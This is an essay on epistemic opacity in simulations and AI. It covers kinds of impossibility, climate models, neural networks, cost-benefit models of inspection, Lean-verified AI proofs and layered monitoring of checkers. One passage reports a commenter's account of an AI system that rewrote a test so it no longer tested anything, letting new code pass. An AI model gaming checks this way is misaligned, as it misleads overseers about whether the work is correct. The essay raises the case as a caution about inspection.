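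Which processes count as essentially opaque depends on what "impossible" means. Durán and Formanek consider four readings. On the logical reading, something is possible if it involves no contradiction. A person checking a billion steps involves no contradiction, so hardly any computation would be essentially opaque. The metaphysical reading depends on what a human being essentially is. Philosophers have disputed such questions since Aristotle, and Durán and Formanek expect that someone would have to settle this one by "dogmatic decree".

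On the physical reading, something is possible if the laws of nature permit it, so what is possible depends on which laws we assume. Suppose a person on Earth has one week to check a computer run that takes place a light year away. Relativity rules this out because it limits how fast signals can travel, while Newtonian physics sets no such limit.

Durán and Formanek choose a fourth, common-sense reading, on which the limits are those of human action: finite time, space and mental capacity. In a footnote to *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik also describes Humphreys' notion of possibility as practical, and lists limits on time, money and computing power.

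The table applies these readings to one person who wants to check a run of a billion steps, which would take more than a lifetime.

| Reading of "impossible" | What it rules out | Is the run essentially opaque to this person? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Contradictions | No |
| Metaphysical | Whatever conflicts with the essence of a human being | It depends on whether a short life is part of that essence |
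| Physical | Whatever breaks the laws of nature | Probably not, since no known law of physics forbids a very long life |
| Practical, in Durán and Formanek's sense | Whatever exceeds human time, space and mental capacity | Yes |
| Practical, in Zednik's sense | Whatever exceeds the agent's time, money and computing power | Yes, until the agent gets better tools |

The two practical readings differ more than they seem to. On Zednik's reading, a system could be essentially opaque to a small company but not to a richer one with no better engineers. Zednik accepts this kind of consequence, since he expects better techniques for explaining AI systems to "reduce the scope of the impossible", although even the best techniques may fail on some systems. His reading makes essential opacity almost the same as pragmatic opacity. Durán and Formanek's reading fits the words "given the nature of X" better,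 because money is not part of an agent's nature, but it still does not make opacity a property of the process.

Humphreys' text does not quite settle the matter. His 2009 paper separates what is possible in principle from what is possible in practice, and Durán and Formanek place essential opacity on the practical side. But the sentence that should explain the contrast, "just as humans cannot in principle see atoms, neither can humans in principle", seems to contain a slip. Durán and Formanek suspect that one "principle" should be "practice".

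### A test: change the resources, then the agent

Opacity can therefore come from at least three sources: the agent's resources, the agent's nature, and the process. Only opacity from the process is strictly ontological. One way to find the source is to imagine giving the agent more time, then more staff, then better tools and records, and finally replacing it with a different kind of agent. The change that removes the opacity points to its source.

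Suppose the engineer with the heat-flow simulation has a log of every update and a calculator that lets her check each one in ten seconds. Checking all 100,000 would take her about 278 hours, or seven weeks of full-time work. The run is opaque to her only because she doesn't have that much time.

Humphreys often mentioned the speed of computers as a source of opacity. Creel objects that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow while it happens, yet people can examine it afterwards using a log.

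A more detailed simulation with a billion updates would take the engineer about 317 years to check without sleep, which is longer than she will live, but a larger staff could finish the work. The log contains the inputs to every update, so people can check different updates at the same time. Working without pause, 1,000 people would finish in about 116 days, or in about 16 months if they worked ordinary 40-hour weeks.

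However, this changes who does the checking as well as the resources available for it. The team has checked every step, but each member has checked only a thousandth of them, so the engineer has to take the others' word for the rest. The run may still be opaque to her under Humphreys' definition.

Schliesser discusses an older case in which this problem was less severe. During the French Revolution, large numbers of human computers produced mathematical tables under a scheme that Charles Babbage later admired. Each needed to understand only one step. The whole was not opaque to the mathematician in charge, because he could, at least in principle, check every step, whereas nobody could check a billion updates.

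Tools raise a similar difficulty. A second program could check the log in seconds, but it is unclear whether a person who relies on that program has surveyed the log, a question familiar from the debate about the four-colour theorem. San Pedro considers the possibility that a scientist's expert knowledge also "absorbs" the opacity of a simulation instead of eliminating it. Anyone who applies the test should therefore say to whom the process has become transparent.

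The last change, to another kind of agent, is a thought experiment. In *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, Boge and Grünke (2019) use a more modest version of Laplace's demon, the intelligence that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, to which nothing would be uncertain. Their demon knows the algorithm and the starting conditions, computes vastly faster than any human, and can trace errors in the hardware and software. If a process is opaque to people but not to this demon, the opacity comes from the limits of human nature.

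Suppose, for example, that training a large language model takes 10²⁵ operations, a realistic number, and that someone has kept a complete log. Eight billion people, each checking one operation every ten seconds, would need about 400 million years to finish, but the demon could check them all easily.

| Process and agent | Change that removes the opacity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 logged updates, one engineer | More time | Budget |
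| A billion logged updates, one engineer | More staff, if the team counts as the agent | The engineer's nature, but only the team's budget |
| 10²⁵ logged operations, all of humanity without computers | A different kind of agent | Human nature |
| A fact about the process that no possible agent could discover | None | The process |

A process can also be opaque for several of these reasons at once. San Pedro holds that opacity comes in degrees and that, when it is essential, the agent's nature sets a lower limit on it. The agent can reduce the opacity by learning more, but not below that limit, and the available resources determine how close to it the agent gets.

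Unlike San Pedro, Boge and Grünke allow an agent's nature to change over time, since people might one day alter their own minds. On their view, even a limit set by human nature need not be permanent. This disagreement has little bearing on a decision due next month.

### Newman against Lenhard and Winsberg

Philosophers of climate science have disagreed about whether the opacity of climate models is avoidable. Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg write in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* (2010) that it is "either extremely difficult or even impossible" to understand complex climate models analytically, that is, to work out which of a model's assumptions account for its successes and failures. In a passage that Creel quotes, they go further and call a form of transparency impossible "by any method" for some of these models.

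When a climate model disagrees with observations, scientists may be unable to say which part is to blame, for three reasons. The model's modules, such as those for the ocean and the atmosphere, interact continually, so scientists cannot test each one separately and add up the results. The modellers also patch the program with ad hoc fixes (kludges). Finally, each model inherits features from older models, and those features are now hard to change.

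The problem has arisen in practice with estimates of equilibrium climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. According to *Fixing High-ECS Models*, a conference abstract that returns to Lenhard and Winsberg's argument, several recent models gave values outside the consensus range, and it is not easy to find out why.

Julian Newman rejects Lenhard and Winsberg's view that the opacity of simulations is unavoidable. In *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt*, he argues that it results from developers' failure to adopt good software practices and is "not a consequence of human limitations". A kludge saves work now but creates more work later, when someone has to find an error or extend the program. Software engineers call this "technical debt".

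Newman's best evidence comes from a commercial program that went through six releases in 17 years. Defects that spanned several components took more than 20 times as many changes to correct as defects in a single component, and were six to eight times as likely to survive into the next release. About 80% of these multi-component defects were in 20% of the components. So a program's design, which people can change, strongly affects how easily they can find its errors.

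The evidence about climate models is more mixed. Newman points out that two researchers had to reconstruct diagrams of eight models from their code, which suggests that the developers had not kept adequate plans. But when one of these researchers and a colleague compared three climate models with three open-source projects, the climate models did well on recorded defects. The pair cautioned that climate modellers might record defects differently or have come to accept a lower standard of code.

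Durán and Formanek reply that good design creates its own opacity through information hiding. A programmer who calls a ready-made square-root routine does not see how it works. The details are irrelevant to the programmer's task but essential at the level below, and if they are wrong, so is the answer. With a clean design, people therefore know where to look for an error, even though they do not see everything at once.

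Newman and his critics seem to be talking about different things. He cares about finding and correcting errors, and says a program can be surveyable even if no human could perform its calculations in real time. Durán and Formanek define opacity by whether someone can check every step of the justification, although they consider this impossible for most simulations and do not require it. The heat-flow program is about as well designed as a program can be, yet a run still has 100,000 updates. Newman is probably right that better engineering would make climate models less opaque, but it would not make a run short enough for a person to check.

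We can also test Lenhard and Winsberg's claim by varying the resources available. Suppose a climate model has 20 modules and scientists have two versions of each. If the modules did not interact, 20 swaps would be enough to show what each one contributes. If they all interact, scientists might need to try all 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. Beisbart reports that a 110-year simulation with HadCM3 takes 220 days on one processor. At that speed, the experiment would take one processor about 630,000 years, but a million processors could finish in less than eight months. This would be extremely expensive, but the opacity is still pragmatic because enough resources could overcome it.

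Even the full set of results might not show which part is responsible. If a model's output is a × b, with a = 2 and b = 3, no experiment can determine how much of the 6 is due to a. The scientists can know everything about how the parts combine and still have no answer, because the question assumes separate contributions that do not exist. "By any method" may be right in this sense. The lack of separate contributions is a feature of the process, but it is odd to call it opacity, since no fact is hidden.

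Creel thinks Lenhard and Winsberg give up on transparency too soon. She accepts that people can't always eliminate opacity, but argues that they can often get the partial transparency they need for a particular task, such as finding a coding error.

### Processes that no possible agent could follow

Boge and Grünke define a kind of opacity that would be ontological in the strict sense. They call it fundamental opacity. Let R(e) again mean that e is a relevant element of the process, and K(X, t, e) that agent X knows e at time t. Leaving out a clause about the agent's nature, their definitions are roughly:

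P is essentially opaque to X ⇔ ∀t ∃e (R(e) ∧ ¬K(X, t, e))

P is fundamentally opaque ⇔ ∀X ∀t ∃e (R(e) ∧ ¬K(X, t, e))

A process is essentially opaque to someone if at every time there is some relevant element that this person does not know. It is fundamentally opaque if the same is true of every agent.

In their formulas, Boge and Grünke replace Humphreys' "impossible" with "never happens", on the grounds that whatever is impossible never happens. But some things that never happen are possible. Suppose someone writes a ten-line program to pick a random number, runs it once, and deletes everything without looking. No one ever learns how that run went, so the run is fundamentally opaque under the formula, even though anyone could have watched it. Boge and Grünke's explanation in words is better: no agent, whatever its nature, will ever be *able* to obtain all the relevant information.

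By this standard, they find that both computer simulations and machine learning are only contingently opaque. Their main example is the software that simulates collisions for the ATLAS experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The source code has about a million lines in several programming languages, which may become a hundred million lines when translated into machine instructions. Reading the source code at ten seconds a line would take one person 116 days without a break, and reading the machine instructions would take almost 32 years. Many people wrote the code, the documentation is "usually sloppy", and there is no small group of developers to ask. The software is therefore hard for physicists to understand, although the demon could read every line.

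Boge and Grünke take an example from physics that might be opaque even to the demon. In Bohmian versions of quantum theory, an elementary particle always has a definite velocity, but no conceivable experiment can reveal its precise value. If the theory is true and the velocity matters, the process is opaque to everyone forever. They present this only as a candidate, and it depends on a disputed interpretation. On the more usual view, the particle has no such hidden velocity, so there is no unknown value to discover.

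The same ambiguity would affect a more ordinary case, a simulation that takes its random numbers from a device that detects radioactive decay. A log would record each number but not why the device gave that one instead of another. On the usual view of quantum theory, nothing determined which number the device gave, so the log leaves nothing out. Ontological opacity requires that there be a fact that matters to the result and that no one can find out, and such facts may be rare. Most programs avoid the issue because they calculate "pseudo-random" numbers from a starting number called a seed, and anyone who has the seed can calculate them again.

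Mathematics might be another source. According to Beisbart, Kaminski and colleagues argued in 2018 that opacity is peculiar to simulations only if it is understood in a mathematical sense. Beisbart's own example, John Conway's Game of Life, illustrates what mathematics can rule out. The game is played on a grid of cells. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The rules are clear, but people find it very difficult to understand how the outcomes arise. Mathematicians have also proved that no algorithm can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out.

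This impossibility comes from the process itself, so neither money nor a faster computer would remove it. But it applies only to prediction. Once a run has taken place, a person with enough time can check each of its finitely many steps, so the run need not be opaque under Humphreys' definition. People who want a shortcut and people who want to inspect the steps can therefore disagree about whether the same system is opaque.

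### Whether the opacity belongs to the system or the observer

Much of this disagreement depends on what kind of thing opacity is taken to be. Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that some writers treat it as a property of an AI system, while others treat it as a relation between the system and someone's means of access to it. Greif reads Humphreys as treating it as a relation. On this reading, opacity is essential "precisely to the extent" that the agent has no realistic means of overcoming real-world constraints, and it need not hold in every logically possible world.

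Greif also separates two obstacles that people tend to confuse. One is complexity, which people can sometimes reduce or model. The other is universality. A computer uses the same few basic operations to model almost anything, so people cannot tell from the operations alone what the model is about. Greif compares the operations to letters of the alphabet, which do not individually depict anything in the way a brush stroke in a painting might.

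The heat-flow program shows the difference. Its update rule also describes how dye spreads along a thin tube of still water, with uᵢ as the concentration of dye instead of the temperature. An engineer who found the program without any labels could check all 100,000 updates and still not know whether it described heat or dye. More staff or the demon's speed would not help her, because the arithmetic is identical in both cases.

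A one-line comment from the programmer would remove this opacity, even though it looks ontological by the test above. The arithmetic never contained the missing information, so the opacity lasts only while the inspector has nothing else to examine. The test therefore has to vary the records available to the inspector as well as the tools. Its result also depends on where one draws the boundary of the process, since a process that includes the programmer's notes was never ontologically opaque.

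For deep neural networks, the remedy is less simple. Greif thinks they combine both obstacles, because they are extremely complex and nobody chose their internal elements to resemble parts of the world. No programmer could supply the missing labels. Greif suspects that the available solutions might not be "reachable or useful" for humans, and that in extreme cases they are beyond human analysis.

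### The kind of opacity in current AI

D. S. Battistoli, a reader of Schliesser's June essay, took the most pessimistic view of large language models. A ruler can send an auditor afterwards to find out why a bureaucracy did something. Battistoli argued that, as far as anyone knows, no auditor can map how a language model produced its output, however long the auditor takes. Schliesser was sympathetic but did not want to rule out developments that would make the internal steps easier to audit. In March he had written that some kind of reverse engineering was presumably possible "with time and effort", although it might involve an "intentional stance", that is, explaining the machine as if it had beliefs and goals.

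The evidence so far favours Schliesser's caution. The arithmetic behind one fragment of text is too long for any one person to check, but enough people could check it together. Knowing what the steps mean is harder, but researchers can now label most of the neurons in some models, which they could not do a few years ago. If better tools keep reducing the part that people cannot interpret, then not all of its opacity was ontological. Beisbart (2026) similarly counts researchers' *current* lack of informative higher-level descriptions among the causes of opacity in machine learning.

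None of this proves that the remainder will disappear. A complete explanation of one answer might have hundreds of thousands of parts, more than human nature allows anyone to take in as a whole. But that opacity would come from human limits, so it would still not be ontological. The claim that every neural network is opaque in principle needs an argument that the opacity would remain for any possible agent. It is hard to see what that argument would be, since a computer can log every operation the program performs.

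Missing records are a more immediate problem. Language models usually use pseudo-random numbers to choose among likely next words. If a company has not kept the seed, the exact prompt and the model version, investigators may never reconstruct a particular answer, no matter how much they spend. Arranging to save these records before the run would have cost little. Pragmatic opacity can therefore become permanent when no one keeps the records.

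Schliesser compares this with aviation, where flight recorders help investigators reconstruct a crash. He writes that language models have no equivalent, and wonders whether one is possible at reasonable cost. People who run a model on their own computers can log every operation, but making sense of the log takes more work than recording it.

The phrase "black box" obscures these differences because it describes only the outsider's position. Eric Loomis's problem with COMPAS was a company's secrecy, not a small budget or human nature. A climate scientist faces a run that is too long and code that colleagues might have organised better. Both could say they are dealing with a black box, and so could a physicist who accepts Bohmian mechanics. Only the physicist has a reason to stop looking, which is the belief that no one will ever measure certain velocities exactly.

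If a supplier says its AI system is a black box, a customer can ask what the supplier has tried. "Nobody can explain this decision" may mean that researchers with the best available tools have failed, or that two engineers tried for a week and then stopped.

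## Weighing the cost of surveillance against the value of the output

In the March essay, Schliesser suggests that one could think about pragmatic opacity with a model that weighs the cost of surveillance against how good or useful the output is. If two engineers gave up after a week, for example, whether they stopped too soon depends on what another week would have cost and what an undiscovered error might cost. Schliesser gives no formula, so the one below is only an illustration.

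### A simple model

Suppose a company uses an AI system to draft contracts. Let p be the probability that a contract contains a serious error, and L the loss if nobody notices it. An inspection costs c and has a probability d of finding the error if there is one. Assume that finding the error in time prevents the loss. Then:

expected cost without inspection = p × L

expected cost with inspection = c + p × (1 − d) × L

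Inspection pays if the second figure is smaller than the first, which is the case when

c < p × d × L

If a system makes an error in 2% of contracts, a reviewer catches 80% of those errors, and each uncaught error costs $50,000, the company should spend at most 0.02 × 0.8 × $50,000 = $800 on reviewing each contract. At that limit, it is worth hiring a lawyer who charges $500 to read a contract, but not one who charges $1,000. If the same system writes product descriptions, where an error costs only $50, the limit at the same rates is 80 cents, which pays for less than two minutes of work at $30 an hour. The process can be equally opaque in both cases, so the company cannot work out how much to spend on monitoring it from its opacity alone.

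The formula also leaves out the cost of producing the output, so a $500 inspection can be worthwhile for a contract that cost 50 cents to generate. Schliesser notes that quality control for a mass-produced product may cost as much as making and packaging it, and on this model that can be rational.

The benefit of the output matters when the company decides whether to use the system at all. Let B be the value of a correct contract, and suppose that a faulty one is worth nothing and that the company discards any in which it finds an error. Then:

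value without inspection = (1 − p) × B − p × L

value with inspection = (1 − p) × B − p × (1 − d) × L − c

If B is $5,000, the company should still pay at most $800 for an inspection. But if B is only $600, an uninspected contract has an expected value of $588 − $1,000 = −$412, and an inspected one is worth $388 − c. The company should use the system only if an inspection costs less than $388.

Inspection also takes time. If it takes t days and each day of delay costs w, it is worthwhile only if c + w × t < p × d × L. If a contract would justify an $800 review with no delay, and each day of delay costs $100, a lawyer who needs three days can charge at most $500. The company bears the delay on every contract, even though 98% of them are fine. A two-day check of a forecast for tomorrow's weather is worth nothing, which is why Schliesser's paraphrase of Humphreys includes the words "in a timely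 manner".

### When the numbers are missing

Using the model requires a value for p, but people who cannot follow a process often do not know its error rate. If p could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the spending limit for inspecting a contract could range from $40 to $4,000.

In an interview that Schliesser quotes, Terence Tao complains that AI systems usually give no good indication of how confident they are in an answer, or else always present it as certain, which makes them less useful. In the model, suppose half of the contracts have a 0.1% chance of containing an error and the other half a 3.9% chance, so the average is still 2%. If the system reported its confidence accurately, the company could tell the two halves apart. The limits would then be $40 and $1,560, and the company would send only the second half to the $500 lawyer. Without that information, it has to send all of them or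 none. Schliesser adds that even a system that reported its confidence accurately would sometimes be wrong.

One can estimate p without following any steps. SusanC, in a comment on Schliesser's June essay, points out that developers test language models on questions with known answers that were not in the training data. If a system answers 150 such questions without a mistake, its error rate on questions of that kind is probably below 2%, since one with a 2% error rate would do this less than 5% of the time. But the contracts may not resemble the test questions.

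The detection rate d can also be unknown. If no inspection can find the error, d is zero, and so is the limit, however large the loss. This would be true of an ontologically opaque process, but it can also happen because the inspector does not know what to look for. The company then has to accept an expected loss of $1,000 per contract or stop using the system.

The formula can also undervalue an inspection because it treats each output separately. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the system for product descriptions has a fault that would cost $50 in each of 1,000 descriptions. An inspection with an 80% chance of finding this fault is worth 80 cents for a single description, but $800 for all 1,000 if it comes before the company publishes any of them. One expensive inspection can therefore be worthwhile even for a system that makes only small mistakes, if the mistakes repeat.

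### Following the process and checking the answer

An inspector can follow the process or check only its output. If someone says that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can confirm it by multiplying. It does not matter how the person found the factors, and retracing a long search for them would take more effort than the multiplication. In this case the process can be completely opaque, and checking the output will still catch almost any error with very little effort.

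Most outputs are harder to check. Alex SL, a commenter on the March essay, notes that one can run a program to see whether it works, and look up whether a paper cited by a language model exists. Finding out whether the model understood the paper takes much more work. Schliesser finds language models inefficient for many purposes because their errors are not visible at a glance.

A check that takes little effort can also stop working without anyone noticing. Another commenter, Moz of Yarramulla, who writes software every day, describes an AI system that rewrote a test so that it no longer tested anything, and the new code then passed. Someone who looked only at the test result would have thought that d was as high as before.

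Tao's remarks about mathematics concern something that a check of the answer leaves out altogether. He describes an AI system as arriving at a proof by helicopter, without the journey. Schliesser interprets this as a trade-off between truth and "informativeness". When mathematicians search for a proof slowly, with many dead ends, they also learn about their tools and about how different fields relate to each other. (The commenter Neville Morley thought the helicopter was too generous a comparison, since one can at least watch which way a helicopter sets off. He preferred an alien teleporter, and Schliesser conceded the point.)

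Schliesser inferred that checking would become harder and more expensive. He argued that once AI has solved the easier problems, people will understand less of the mathematics around the remaining answers, so only very skilled people will be able to check them. The proofs that appeared later in 2026 only partly support this, because a computer can now do much of the checking.

### Proofs checked by Lean

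Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people or AI systems write a theorem and its proof as code. A part of Lean called the kernel then checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. OpenAI reports that Tao recommends this kind of verification because AI systems can produce polished-looking arguments in which the weak step is hard to see.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one version of the kernel checks all of Mathlib, Lean's 2.5-million-line library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds. A person spending ten seconds on each line would need about 290 days without a break.

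One of the proofs that Lean has checked settles the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which is about polynomials whose inputs are bits and whose values lie between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial's value when someone flips that bit, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example:

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

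Flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes the value by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, which is half the time, so its influence is 0.02. Let v be the variance of the polynomial's values and d its degree (no longer the detection rate). By the theorem, some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, however many bits there are. So a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the input than an ordinary computer needs.

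Anyone can check the four-bit example, but no number of examples would prove the theorem. The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) found a proof with a research system that used a non-public Anthropic model. The system completed the proof on the third day of the run, and Lean accepted it.

Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he had not yet understood the proof. He believed it anyway because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had gone over it and understood it. Four of those experts had already written an explanation, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), which organizes the argument around four main steps and accepts a weaker numerical result to make the ideas clearer. The four used Anthropic's public models while working to understand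 the proof. When Aaronson wrote, many steps of the proof were opaque to him under Humphreys' definition, but not to these experts.

Human mathematicians had already proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups (the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry). The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 people. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in Lean in 24 days. The Lean version has about 43.1 million lines.

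Most of the problems Axiom found in the published articles were minor, such as misprints, but 34 were more noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) describes taking a different route around the faulty argument. Mathematicians had therefore relied for decades on a proof whose published steps did not all work. The proof's 15,000 pages had been too many for anyone to check thoroughly, so the machine did not replace careful human surveillance of the whole.

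### What a cheap check leaves unknown

In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson notes that none of the AI results with Lean certificates has needed a retraction so far, although several without them have. But Lean's kernel checks only whether the code proves the formal statement, and people usually want to know more than that.

People relying on a proof checked in Lean first need to know whether the formal statement is the right one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. Someone might write in Lean that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no one could prove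 it. A mistake in the other direction is more dangerous because it can make the statement easier to prove than the real theorem.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main result. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean" could easily think the code covered the main result.

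In the classification of finite simple groups, about 5,600 lines of code define what the theorem means. At a minute a line, an expert could read them in about 93 hours. Reading all 43.1 million lines at that speed would take 82 years. According to the Xena blog, its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions in the classification. The blog describes the existence of a proof as the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This seems reasonable if the likely mistake is a definition that leaves a real group off the list, because the theorem would then be false. A proof is weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad.

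Readers may also want to know whether the argument in the written paper is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) points out that an AI system can change an argument while translating it into Lean, and identifies such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The formal proof can still establish the theorem, but it does not show that the written argument is correct. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. That result covers every possible text, so we cannot infer from it how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong.

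Running the check can also require hardware that some people don't have. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the 13 million lines exhausted the memory of the author's computer, and Anthropic had to lend the author a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Someone without such a machine has to take another person's word that the check succeeded.

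Finally, people may have no idea why a theorem is true even after its proof has been successfully checked. OpenAI's October papers included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to solve certain problems even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture for many years. In messages that Aaronson, her husband, quotes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), she calls the paper so badly written that no one could read it without help from AI. Even with the Lean certificate, she had to ask a language model for a reasonable statement of one key part, which it assembled from claims scattered throughout the paper.

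In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman argues that believing a theorem because Lean accepted it is "basically an appeal to authority". Friedman borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis. If you try to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points, you fail, and the failure convinces you that two is the maximum. A certificate for the same fact would not give you that experience.

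The objection is less damaging than it sounds, because mathematicians have always relied on theorems whose proofs they have not read. But it does identify a benefit of surveillance that the simple model omits. Let V be the value of what the inspector learns from following the process, apart from any error. Inspection then pays if

c < p × d × L + V

Once Lean has checked a proof and someone has checked the statement, p is very small and the first term is close to zero, so V is the main reason left to read the proof. Aaronson expects mathematicians to spend years on the 17.4-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because they won't be satisfied until they can explain and reconstruct its ideas themselves. Schliesser's prediction therefore holds better for understanding a proof than for finding its errors.

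### Why STOC wants a video

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now asks authors to show that they understand their own papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* justifies this by saying that AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem "without the need for the authors to understand the problem". The committee does not want speakers who cannot answer basic questions about their results.

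Each submission to the 2027 conference therefore needs a video. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a listed author must appear on screen and spend 20 to 30 minutes explaining the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the technical difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but not to give the talk. The video is meant to test whether the people who submitted the proof understand it, rather than whether the theorem is true, so it must not correct an error in the paper or supply a missing proof.

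The rule also moves much of the work from reviewers to authors. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years, and STOC lists 1,665. Watching a 25-minute video for every paper would take about 694 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. Committee members do not have to watch any of the videos, but reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

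It is unclear how well recorded explanations will work. A recorded speaker does not have to answer questions, which is the committee's concern, and an author could memorize an explanation written by a language model. A live examination would be harder to pass without understanding, but it would take far more resources. The committee describes all its new policies as experiments.

### Monitors that need monitoring

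STOC also lets reviewers use language models to evaluate papers, and expects them to describe how they did so. AI has contributed to the flood of papers and also helps reviewers cope with it, and the conference needs another rule to keep track of how reviewers use it. Schliesser calls this kind of loop "the recursive Humphreys engine". People introduce something to deal with opacity, it creates more opacity, and they introduce something else to deal with that.

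Schliesser's historical example comes from Rousseau's *Third Discourse* of 1755. The head of an estate can oversee it in person, but the ruler of a nation cannot survey the whole population, so the ruler appoints officials, tax collectors and viceroys. These intermediaries know what happens in the provinces, but the ruler cannot see everything they do. Schliesser calls this second-order opacity. The ruler might respond by appointing inspectors to watch the officials, or by making the population easier to survey directly, for example through a census. Both methods need more staff and more records, which produce third-order opacity. Schliesser adds that Adam Smith, influenced by Rousseau and by scandals at the East India Company, began to analyse what economists now call principal-agent problems. In these, people who act for others know more than their employers and may pursue their own interests.

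Schliesser expects the same of machines that check AI, since they will need diagnostic tools and repairs and will be opaque themselves. Lean is already an example. AI agents have turned out to be good at finding bugs in its kernel, so de Moura and colleagues added four more kernels to recheck proofs. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote one of them under close human supervision and proved that it was consistent. The official kernel checked that proof. A bug in the software that compiles or runs the new kernel could still make it fail, so the supervisor used AI to translate the kernel into another programming language and a further tool to prove that the translation was faithful.

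Each new layer in this apparent regress deals with a smaller risk than the one before. De Moura thinks the compilers and runtimes of both languages are very unlikely to share a bug, so a false proof that passed one kernel because of a compiler or runtime bug would probably fail in the other. The earlier formula shows why it can be rational to stop adding layers. Suppose the company with the $50,000 contracts can order any number of inspections, and each finds 80% of the errors the earlier ones missed.

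| Inspection | Share of all errors it finds | Most that it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | $800 |
| Second | 16% | $160 |
| Third | 3.2% | $32 |
| Fourth | 0.64% | $6.40 |

If every inspection costs $100, the company should buy two. It will still miss 4% of the errors, but finding more would cost more than it saves. Schliesser allows for this when he lists diminishing returns among the limits on the growth of monitoring.

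The table assumes that the inspections are independent. If all four inspectors use the same language model, the last three may find nothing that the first one missed, and the company may not know enough about the model to predict this. Schliesser also worries that people will lose the skills they need to deal with failures as AI takes over their work. In that case, d would fall over time even if the company kept paying for the same inspections.

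Some readers doubted that technology must make things more opaque. One commenter on Schliesser's Substack version of the June essay described the computer systems behind US Social Security as arcane, slow and error-prone, and guessed that language models could make such systems considerably more legible in the coming decades. Kenny Easwaran wrote that relying on a language model is much like relying on a human expert. He thought earlier computerization had made things more transparent and that language models were partly reversing that.

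Schliesser agreed about human experts, but replied that earlier computerization had also created opacity. Many databases meant to provide transparency now have almost nobody who can maintain them. Another commenter objected that the comparison with experts overlooks the precautions people take with humans. Employers expect to train a new expert, and colleagues review the expert's work, whereas many people who want to use a language model assume that neither is necessary. This objection is an argument for spending more on inspection, and it can hold even if language models and human experts are opaque in the same way.

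### Auditors, flight recorders and written reasoning

D. S. Battistoli argued that no auditor can reconstruct how a language model reached an output, and supported the point with a hiring system that Amazon had tried to build. The system learned from the CVs of Amazon's staff and their later performance. Because the company had tended to hire and promote men, the system marked down CVs that contained terms referring to women and favoured those with words such as "conquered". As Battistoli tells it, Amazon had a good idea which data caused the problem, but repeated retraining did not fix it, and the company abandoned the system.

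This example supports Battistoli less than it might seem to, because Amazon found the bias without mapping the system's internal steps. However, it could not repair the system. In the simple model, a company avoids the loss once it has found the error, but Amazon could avoid it only by giving up the benefit too. Battistoli thinks the only real safeguard may be a parallel human bureaucracy that can take over when the AI system fails, which would mean paying for the whole process twice.

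Schliesser is more interested in learning from failures. If a component fails in an aircraft, investigators can often work backwards from the damage to the cause, and the industry can then change the design. He learned about this from George Smith, a philosopher who also specialized in turbine failures. Flight recorders help, but investigators often have to reassemble the wreckage as well. If the process includes a language model, investigators may be unable to trace a failure to its cause, so people learn less from it.

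A flight recorder costs money on every flight, though most flights need no investigation. Let r be the cost of recording one run, q the probability that the run fails, g how much the recording raises the chance of finding the cause, and F the future losses that people could prevent by knowing it. Recording is worth the cost if r < q × g × F. If one run in 10,000 fails, g is 50% and F is $200,000, recording is worth up to $10 per run. Saving a language model's prompt, version and random seed should cost far less than that, but g is doubtful because investigators might be able to replay the failure exactly and still not understand it.

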